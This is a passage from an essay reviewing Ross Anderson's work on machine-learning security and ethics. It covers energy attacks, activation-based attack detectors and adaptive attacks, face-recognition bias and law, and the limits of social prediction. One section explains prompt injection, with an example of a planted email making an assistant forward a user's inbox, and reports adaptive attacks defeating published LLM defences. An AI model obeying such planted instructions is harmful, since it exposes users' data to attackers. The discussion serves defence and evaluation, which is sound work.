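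For text, the version that Anderson cites reports a maximum of about 200 times the energy but only 70 times the time. Even the energy figure did not hold in the later version. On one language test with 15-character inputs, the ratio of energy for attack text to energy for ordinary text fell from 149 to about 5, mostly because the baseline had changed. The estimated energy for ordinary text on a simulated chip rose from 14 to 511 millijoules, while the figure for attack text rose only from about 2,150 to 2,450. The later Azure result supports Anderson's claim about language systems much better.

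The paper proposes measuring how much time or energy normal inputs take, setting a limit and returning an error message when an input exceeds it. Limiting the number of requests is not enough, because a single request can use so much. A cut-off suits a phone whose battery is at risk, but a car still has to act when a street scene takes too long to process. Its designers have to plan for the slowest case and provide a safe fallback, such as slowing to a stop in its lane while alerting the driver.

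The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes later research that extended the attack to other kinds of model, including object detectors. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), attackers can also poison the training data or alter a trained model's weights so that the model uses more energy to run.

### Clean inputs, radar and alarms

Anderson first recommends looking at the system from end to end. Web engineers already clean the inputs to their services, pay people to try to break in, give outsiders a way to report flaws and send out updates. He thinks people who build learning systems should do the same.

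His 2021 slides include an example of why inputs need cleaning. Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, includes invisible characters, letters from different alphabets that look identical, and control codes that switch between left-to-right and right-to-left writing. These control codes can make an English email appear to ask for a payment to account 123 while its Spanish machine translation gives account 321. Removing or normalising such characters before translation is ordinary software engineering and requires no change to the model. A photograph of a road sign is harder to clean because there is no list of forbidden pixels to remove.

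*New Directions?* offers two opposing strategies for cars. The first is to make the vision system less sensitive, as at least one manufacturer's supplier or design team had done by 2020, and to add radar and ultrasonic sensors so that the car relies less on its camera. An attacker then has to deceive several sensors that work on different physical principles. However, a less sensitive camera also misses more real objects, and radar cannot read speed-limit signs.

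The other strategy is to make one learned component so fragile that an attack sets off an alarm. The car can then switch to a cautious mode, or stop and wait for a human to drive. Anderson uses the term "situational awareness" for a system's ability to detect a possible attack and change its behaviour.

Anderson argues in the slides that alarms are often cheaper than engineered robustness. Making a network robust to adversarial examples worsens its normal performance, and the owner bears that loss every day, even if nobody attacks. If attacks are possible but rare, and hard to carry out on a large scale, it may be cheaper to detect them. He notes that people live this way too, since "we can't all live in castles and drive around in armoured cars".

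The argument depends on attacks being rare and hard to scale. That is plausible for stickers, which somebody has to put on each sign, but much less so for an online translator, where an attacker can send the same text a million times. There must also be a safe way to respond to an alarm. If a sticker can make every passing car stop, that may be all the attacker wants, just as attackers could use Mastercard's limit on guesses to block other people's cards.

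### Forbidden activations

The group's own alarm works by training a network to avoid certain internal behaviour. If that behaviour appears, it suggests an attack. Anderson compares this to bringing up children to be polite, so that if they come home from school using forbidden words, their parents can tell they have been in bad company.

*The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2018) gives the original design. Engineers run the training images through a network and record the largest activation in each layer (an activation is the number that a unit passes on). They set a threshold for each layer near this maximum, then retrain the network with a penalty for exceeding it. In use, the system raises an alarm if any activation exceeds its layer's threshold. The check is a simple comparison, so it adds almost no computation and suits cheap devices with small batteries.

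The researchers tested three networks, one on handwritten digits and two on small colour photographs. They kept the false-alarm rate on clean images below 1 percent. The table shows the share of successful attacks that the alarm detected.

| Attack | Digits (LeNet5) | Photographs (M-CifarNet) | Photographs (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, small change (e = 0.02) | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| One step, larger change (e = 0.1) | 88% | 64% | 92% |
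| Projected gradient descent (many steps) | 64% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepFool (many steps, seeks the smallest change) | 14% | 3% | 5% |

The alarm detects crude attacks well but subtle ones poorly. A small one-step change cut M-CifarNet's accuracy from 89 to 4 percent, and the alarm missed nearly all of the successful attacks. The paper acknowledges that repeated optimisation can break the defence, which is meant to stop large-scale attacks that take little computation. MagNet, a rival detector, caught every DeepFool attack in the paper's comparison on digits, but it needed 20 percent more computation.

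A false alarm rate just under 1 percent is also too high for some uses. If each picture had a 1 percent chance of setting off a false alarm, a car camera that took 30 pictures a second would set one off about every three seconds. Engineers could make the system wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but that would give a real attack more time to work. Uber's engineers faced a similar choice when they delayed braking in Tempe.

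*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020), the version that Anderson cites, adds a mathematical guarantee that the defence will detect altered inputs for certain sizes of change. Size here means the largest change to any one input value, like e in the linear example. The guarantee depends on an assumption about the data, and an attacker can still look for changes outside the sizes it covers.

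### Attackers who know the defence

Detection has a poor record, although it looks easier than robustness. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* notes that researchers later broke most detection methods with adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. For example, an attacker who knows that a detector flags large activations can search for an image that fools the classifier while keeping the activations small.

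Anderson's group replies with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key. The choice of taboos can serve as that key. One network might limit activations in its first layer, while another might forbid certain ranges in every layer. A manufacturer could give its industrial and consumer products different taboos, so that an attack developed on one should fail on the other, and could change the key after a successful attack.

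The evidence for this reply is thin. *The Taboo Trap* compares three sets of taboos on the digit network. They detected between 61 and 94 percent of projected gradient descent attacks, so the choice of taboos matters. But none of the three caught more than 12 percent of DeepFool attacks, and changing a key does not help much if the attack defeats every key. The comparison also uses standard attacks, whereas the claim concerns attackers who know the design and are trying to work out the key. *The Taboo Trap* acknowledges that they could do so by feeding in various inputs. An attacker who tests a system with a good cryptographic key learns nothing useful about the key, but she learns something about a taboo detector's limits from every alarm. If she can buy the same car, she can test it in private for as long as she likes.

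Research on language models has strengthened the objection. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against people who try to make language models break their rules or obey planted instructions. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, largely because they had tested against fixed collections of known attacks. Alarms are still useful because they can catch the many real attackers who are lazy, but a detection rate measured on old attacks is weak evidence of how well they will work against a determined opponent.

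Alarms on suspicious queries may be a more promising defence. Anderson cites work by N. Asokan and colleagues on detecting queries that would help someone copy a model, and suggests that such alarms may prove the cheapest option. They track a customer's behaviour over time, as banks do to spot stolen cards. A patient attacker can spread her queries over many accounts, but this takes time and money.

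### Instructions hidden in data

Anderson ends his discussion of attacks by warning that machine learning blurs the boundary between code and data, and that people will game systems driven by data. He does not discuss prompt injection, which became a practical problem after 2020, when companies connected language models to email, websites and other software. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. A user might ask an assistant to summarise her inbox, and one of the messages might contain an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. The attacker does not have to tamper with the model, its training data or the user's computer.

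Databases once had a similar weakness, because programs mixed commands with text that users had typed. Programmers largely solved it by sending the two separately. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that this remedy does not work for language models. A model receives its instructions and the document it is processing as one sequence of tokens, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between them. The centre advised designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage they can do.

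One way to do this is to put the boundary outside the model. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, has one language model turn the user's request into a short program before it sees any untrusted text. A separate model reads the emails or web pages but cannot send messages or use other tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break the rules. A malicious email can still make its own summary inaccurate, but it cannot add a step to the program. CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an unprotected assistant, and somebody has to write the rules.

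## Face recognition, biased models and predictions about people

Coloured spectacles can fool a face recognition system, but Anderson worries more about systems that recognise people correctly, because they make it cheap to watch a whole population. He also worries about software that companies sell to forecast crime or job performance, because he thinks it barely works.

### Cameras in the high street

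In 1998 the London borough of Newham put cameras in its high street and announced that a computer was constantly checking the crowd for several hundred known local criminals. Reported burglary, shoplifting and street crime fell significantly. The borough later admitted that the system held only 20 or 25 faces and had never recognised any of them. If the cameras did reduce crime, it was because people believed the announcement. Anderson uses the case in his chapter *Biometrics* as an example of security theatre.

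People are also bad at matching strangers to photographs. Psychologists at the University of Westminster gave each of 44 students four credit cards with different photographs and sent them past experienced supermarket cashiers who knew about the experiment. None of the cashiers could tell an old photo of the right student from a photo of a similar-looking stranger.

Deep networks transformed face recognition software after 2012. A network converts a photo of a face into a list of numbers, and engineers train it so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists. The software reports a match when two lists are closer than a set threshold. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that when the best algorithms searched a gallery of 12 million people, they missed someone who was in it about 0.1 percent of the time. In about 5 percent of images, though,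 the correct match had such low confidence that a human had to check it. The Japanese supplier NEC reported an error rate of 0.07 percent on a gallery of the same size in NIST's 2025 tests. Blurred video from street cameras is harder to match than a mugshot.

NIST also found that American algorithms comparing two photos wrongly matched Asians, African Americans and American Indians significantly more often than white people. In searches of a gallery, African American women had the highest false positive rate. Algorithms developed in Asia did equally well on Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training data matter. A network trained on few faces from one group may give those faces lists of numbers that are too similar, so more pairs of strangers fall within the threshold.

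### A hundred false alarms

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are wanted, and the system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It will raise about 100 false alarms. Even if it spots all 10 wanted people, officers who stop everyone it flags will be wrong 10 times out of 11.

The false positive rate also rises with the length of the watchlist. If any two strangers have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a list of 1,000 people produces the 0.1 percent rate in the example, and a list of 10,000 produces about 1 percent, or 1,000 false alarms. American border officials had this problem when they scanned two fingers of each visitor and searched a database of 6 million people. In 2004 a false match rate of 0.31 percent overwhelmed them, and they switched to scanning all ten fingers.

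London's police now get far fewer false alarms than in the example. The Metropolitan Police reported in 2025 that its live cameras had scanned just over 3 million faces in a year, leading to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. At that rate, a crowd of 100,000 would produce a false alarm only about one time in three. A strict threshold reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people, and the police cannot count the people it misses. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias, but a test of different software, which British police use to search stored mugshots, also found more false matches for Black people. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one low threshold, the software produced false matches in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people.

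### Bans and court rulings

Political resistance to face recognition grew quickly just before Anderson finished the book. Google decided in 2018 not to sell the technology through its cloud service until governments regulated it, and in May 2019 San Francisco banned its own agencies from using it. The American Civil Liberties Union showed that Amazon's system falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. In June 2020, after worldwide protests over racism and policing, Amazon announced a one-year pause in sales to the police, which it later extended indefinitely. IBM and Microsoft announced they would stop selling such products. Anderson points out that smaller companies could still sell the technology, and that the large ones then lobbied for regulation.

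In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had broken privacy, data protection and equality law in its use of face recognition. The judges objected that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. They did not ban the technology, and the force resumed using it after rewriting its policies. In December 2025 the British government began consulting on a law specifically for police face recognition.

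The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since February 2025 has prohibited companies from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It also prohibits the police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding kidnap victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Anderson warned that a system trained on mugshots can always match a passer-by to the robber who looks most like them, and that this can be deadly where the police are quick to shoot. Detroit police had already arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in January 2020, after software matched a blurred shop video to his driving licence photo. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face recognition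 match.

### Cheaper surveillance

In *New Directions?*, Anderson argues that machine learning helps to entrench the largest technology companies, shifts the balance from privacy towards surveillance, and makes authoritarian government easier.

Anderson's argument about surveillance is mainly about cost. British police investigating three similar rapes once had to pay phone companies thousands of pounds for records showing which phones had been near all three places. After the state had spent hundreds of millions on databases, the same search took one query. Face recognition similarly reduces the cost of surveillance by camera. Officers used to watch recordings after a crime, but software can follow everyone in real time. Chinese companies were training cameras to raise an alert when a passer-by looked Uighur or Tibetan, and Russia used cameras to catch people breaking coronavirus quarantine.

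Anderson warns that watching more people does not necessarily catch more terrorists, so investigators should think twice before collecting more data. His example of a successful search is West Germany's hunt for the Baader-Meinhof group in the late 1970s. Investigators looked for rented flats with irregular peaks in utility use, where the rent and electricity bills were paid by transfers from a series of different places. This gave them several hundred addresses, including several safe houses. The method worked because people hiding in a flat leave distinctive traces and detectives could visit a few hundred addresses. By contrast, the US National Security Agency spent over $100 million on a programme to analyse Americans' call records and got two leads and one significant investigation from it.

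On corporate power, Anderson argues that the largest companies now offer their learning systems as platforms for others to build on, so hundreds of firms may come to rely on them and inherit their faults. His complaint in *Beyond "Computer Says No"* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dictate policy on face recognition outside China is weaker. He also calls the technology a commodity that lesser companies will happily sell, which suggests that the big companies had less control over it than he feared.

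### Prejudice from the training data

Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she". Aylin Caliskan, then a researcher at Princeton, noticed that translation software used "he" when translating Turkish sentences about doctors into English, and "she" for sentences about nurses. With Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, she traced the problem to how language software of the time represented words.

That software gave each word a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar ways got similar lists. To score a word, the researchers took its average similarity to a set of pleasant words and subtracted its average similarity to a set of unpleasant ones. Names common among white Americans scored higher than names common among Black Americans. The researchers also compared the names of occupations with female words such as "woman" and "she". These scores correlated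 at 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The software had therefore learned a true statistic along with the prejudice, though the share of nurses who are women doesn't justify assuming that a particular nurse is a woman.

Anderson writes that essentially all translation systems in use were sexist and racist. This claim goes further than the study, which mainly measured the lists of numbers and used translation as an illustration. Google dealt with the Turkish problem in 2018 by showing both feminine and masculine translations, which corrects the result without removing the association from the training data.

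Discrimination of this kind is older than neural networks. In what is called redlining, insurers set premiums by the claims in each postcode, and people in many minority areas paid high prices or could not get cover, which broke anti-discrimination laws. Deleting race from the data does not prevent this, because a postcode can stand in for race. In his second edition (2008), Anderson warned that anyone who builds an intrusion detector by data mining risks discriminating, and that with a neural network "defending yourself could be hard", because nobody can tell a court what rules it follows. He added that opaque rules could breach European data protection law, which he said entitled citizens to know the algorithms.

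European judges have since made that right more precise. An Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. This is more demanding than Anderson's version for a company that uses a neural network, because printing out millions of weights would explain nothing.

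### Perception, judgement and prediction

Anderson also complains about snake oil, citing a venture capital company's estimate that 40 percent of "AI" start-ups made no material use of machine learning. He adopts a classification by Narayanan to separate real progress from marketing.

Machine learning has made real progress on perception, such as recognising faces and songs, transcribing speech and reading medical scans. It has made some progress on judgement, such as filtering spam and hate speech or recommending content, where even skilled people disagree about difficult cases. According to Anderson, it has made no progress on social prediction, which means forecasting a person's future, such as an employee's performance, a pupil's results or a suspect's future crimes. In the 2019 talk that made this classification well known, Narayanan called social prediction "fundamentally dubious".

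Hiring software shows why it is hard to make predictions about people, even before anyone chooses an algorithm. Manish Raghavan and colleagues found dozens of companies that claimed to match applicants to an employer's needs, and most also promised not to discriminate. Few employers keep comprehensive records of how well their staff perform, so it is unclear what examples the software could learn from. Applicants also game the software, for example by adding "Oxford" or "Cambridge" to a CV in white text that only a computer will read. In May 2025 a US federal judge let applicants over 40 bring a collective age discrimination case against Workday, which sells software for screening applications. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated, but it brought the situation Anderson described in 2008 a step closer.

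### Six outcomes and 160 teams

Anderson's main evidence about social prediction is *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), a study led by the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik. It used a survey that had followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. The organisers gave competing teams thousands of answers from the interviews up to age 9, and the age-15 results for some of the families. For the remaining families, the teams had to predict the child's school grades and perseverance at 15, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

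The organisers scored 160 teams by R², which compares a model with the crude method of predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from predicting the average).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everybody has an R² of 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and close to 0 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is √0.8, or about 89 percent, of the error from predicting the average. The best models were only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert. The teams also tended to fail on the same families whatever technique they used, which suggests that the data lacked something important about those families.

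Some of these models would have looked much better if judged by plain accuracy. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* (2025) gives the eviction rate in the training data as 6 percent. A program that predicts that nobody will be evicted is therefore right about 94 percent of the time but is useless for finding families who need help.

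Anderson's account of the result is nearly correct. He says simple regressions do "as well" as machine learning, but they did slightly worse. He also counts over 400 collaborators, which is closer to the 457 researchers who applied than to the number who submitted predictions.

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, attributed the failure either to luck playing a major role in life or to social scientists missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in depth to look for reasons, and reported in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that one was that important events could happen between the last survey and the outcome. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cautions that six outcomes in one survey cannot establish that lives are inherently unpredictable, since larger datasets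 with better information might allow better predictions.

Salganik's group has since addressed the objection about the number of outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The procedure raised the median R² by only 0.01 compared with a regression on a single variable.

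Some outcomes were much more predictable, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the main carer was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But for height, a model given only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did about as well as the contest's overall winner.

The researchers used only 2,121 families and tried to predict six years ahead, which is harder than forecasting weeks or months ahead, as many agencies need to do. But more data may not help much if they are the wrong data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) found that a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than government records on a whole population, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

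### Judges, police and school essays

The best-known evidence against Anderson's claim comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant should await trial in jail. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, then simulated releasing those with the lowest predicted risk. The simulated policy cut missed appearances by about 25 percent while jailing as many people as the judges had. It could instead have jailed about 42 percent fewer people with no increase in missed appearances.

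Such comparisons are difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, and the judges may have noticed something in court that was not in the data. The researchers dealt with this partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who saw similar defendants, so their result is hard to dismiss. But a model can do better than judges without making accurate forecasts, because the judges may be inconsistent or swayed by irrelevant details. Even a model with a low R² can rank thousands of people well enough to improve the average decision while being wrong about many of them.

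The model also may not need to be complicated. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to predict reoffending. It was right about 65 percent of the time, and a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well. A simulation also assumes that judges follow the model's advice. Megan Stevenson found that when Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

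Anderson expects such tools to reproduce existing social biases and to give politicians an excuse to continue with ineffective but popular policies. He says predictive policing may likewise just be a way to use a computer to justify rounding up "the usual suspects". Suppose that two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have patrolled one of them more and so have recorded more offences there. A model trained on those records will send more patrols to that district, where officers will record still more offences. The forecasts can also be inaccurate. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that a commercial system had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime.

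Language models provide a newer kind of counterexample, because they can use information that a survey would not have recorded. In *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025), models given essays by 11-year-olds predicted how much education the children would have by age 33, about as well as, or better than, predictions based on genetic data or teachers' assessments. Part of this success probably comes from recognising how able a child already is, which is closer to perception than to prediction.

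Anderson called Narayanan's claim falsifiable and suggested checking it in 2030, when there might be a fourth edition. As of 2026, "no progress" is too strong, given the results on bail and school essays. The narrower claim that elaborate models add little to a few well-chosen variables has held up on survey data, and on far more outcomes than Anderson knew about. But Cantrell and colleagues did not test language models or the newer models pretrained on many kinds of tables, so their result could still change before 2030.

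### What Facebook likes reveal

Anderson also writes that an observer can work out whether someone is straight or gay, most of the time, from as few as four Facebook likes. This task differs from the predictions about people that he is sceptical of. Sexual orientation is a present trait that already affects what a person likes, so the evidence exists when the model is used, whereas a teenager's future eviction may depend on an illness or a redundancy that has not happened yet.

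The likes study, by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, is also less impressive than it sounds. The Wilson Quarterly's *Be Careful What You "Like"* reports that the model correctly identified male users' homosexuality 88 percent of the time, although fewer than 5 percent of gay users had liked anything obviously connected to it. The Week's *Facebook* explains that, given one random gay man and one random straight man, the model could tell which was which 88 percent of the time. In practice, people don't come in such pairs. A model with that score might correctly identify 80 percent of gay men while wrongly flagging 20 percent of straight men. Among 1,000 men, 50 of whom are gay, it would flag 40 gay men and 190 straight ones.

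The technique can do harm despite those errors. One of Anderson's examples in *New Directions?* is a gay man in Tehran, where homosexuality is a capital offence. A police force willing to question 230 men to find the 40 who are gay could use such a list, and the 190 straight men on it would be in danger too.

### Existing law first

Anderson thinks that most problems in AI ethics are old ones that researchers had faced for years when they applied ordinary statistics to personal records. Linear regression, now often sold as machine learning, is about a century old. He therefore recommends starting with existing law and policy, and with what doctors, teachers and other professionals have learned from handling confidential records. These professionals know, for example, that teachers expect less of children who have had contact with social services. A program that labels a child as a future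 criminal could do the same damage with even less justification, and privacy law and child welfare law are both reasons not to share such labels.

Anderson suggests four principles for data projects, taken from a report on the ethics of health data. Those who start a project should respect the individuals concerned, respect their human rights, involve those affected in deciding what is reasonable, and remain accountable afterwards. He distrusts corporate ethics boards as a substitute. In 2016 a London hospital gave Google's DeepMind the identifiable records of all 1.6 million of its patients, without their consent, to help develop an app for detecting kidney injury. DeepMind had set up an ethics board, but an eminent member resigned and called it window-dressing. The privacy regulator reprimanded the hospital under existing law.

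The South Wales ruling also supports Anderson's advice, since the judges needed no special law on face recognition to find against the police. But they ruled three years after the force began using its cameras in public, and only because a Cardiff man whose face the police had probably scanned was willing to sue. The AI Act instead sets some limits in advance. Since February 2025 it has prohibited using AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality assessment, that someone will commit a crime. The police may still use software to help assess a person's involvement in a crime if they already have objective facts linking that person to it.
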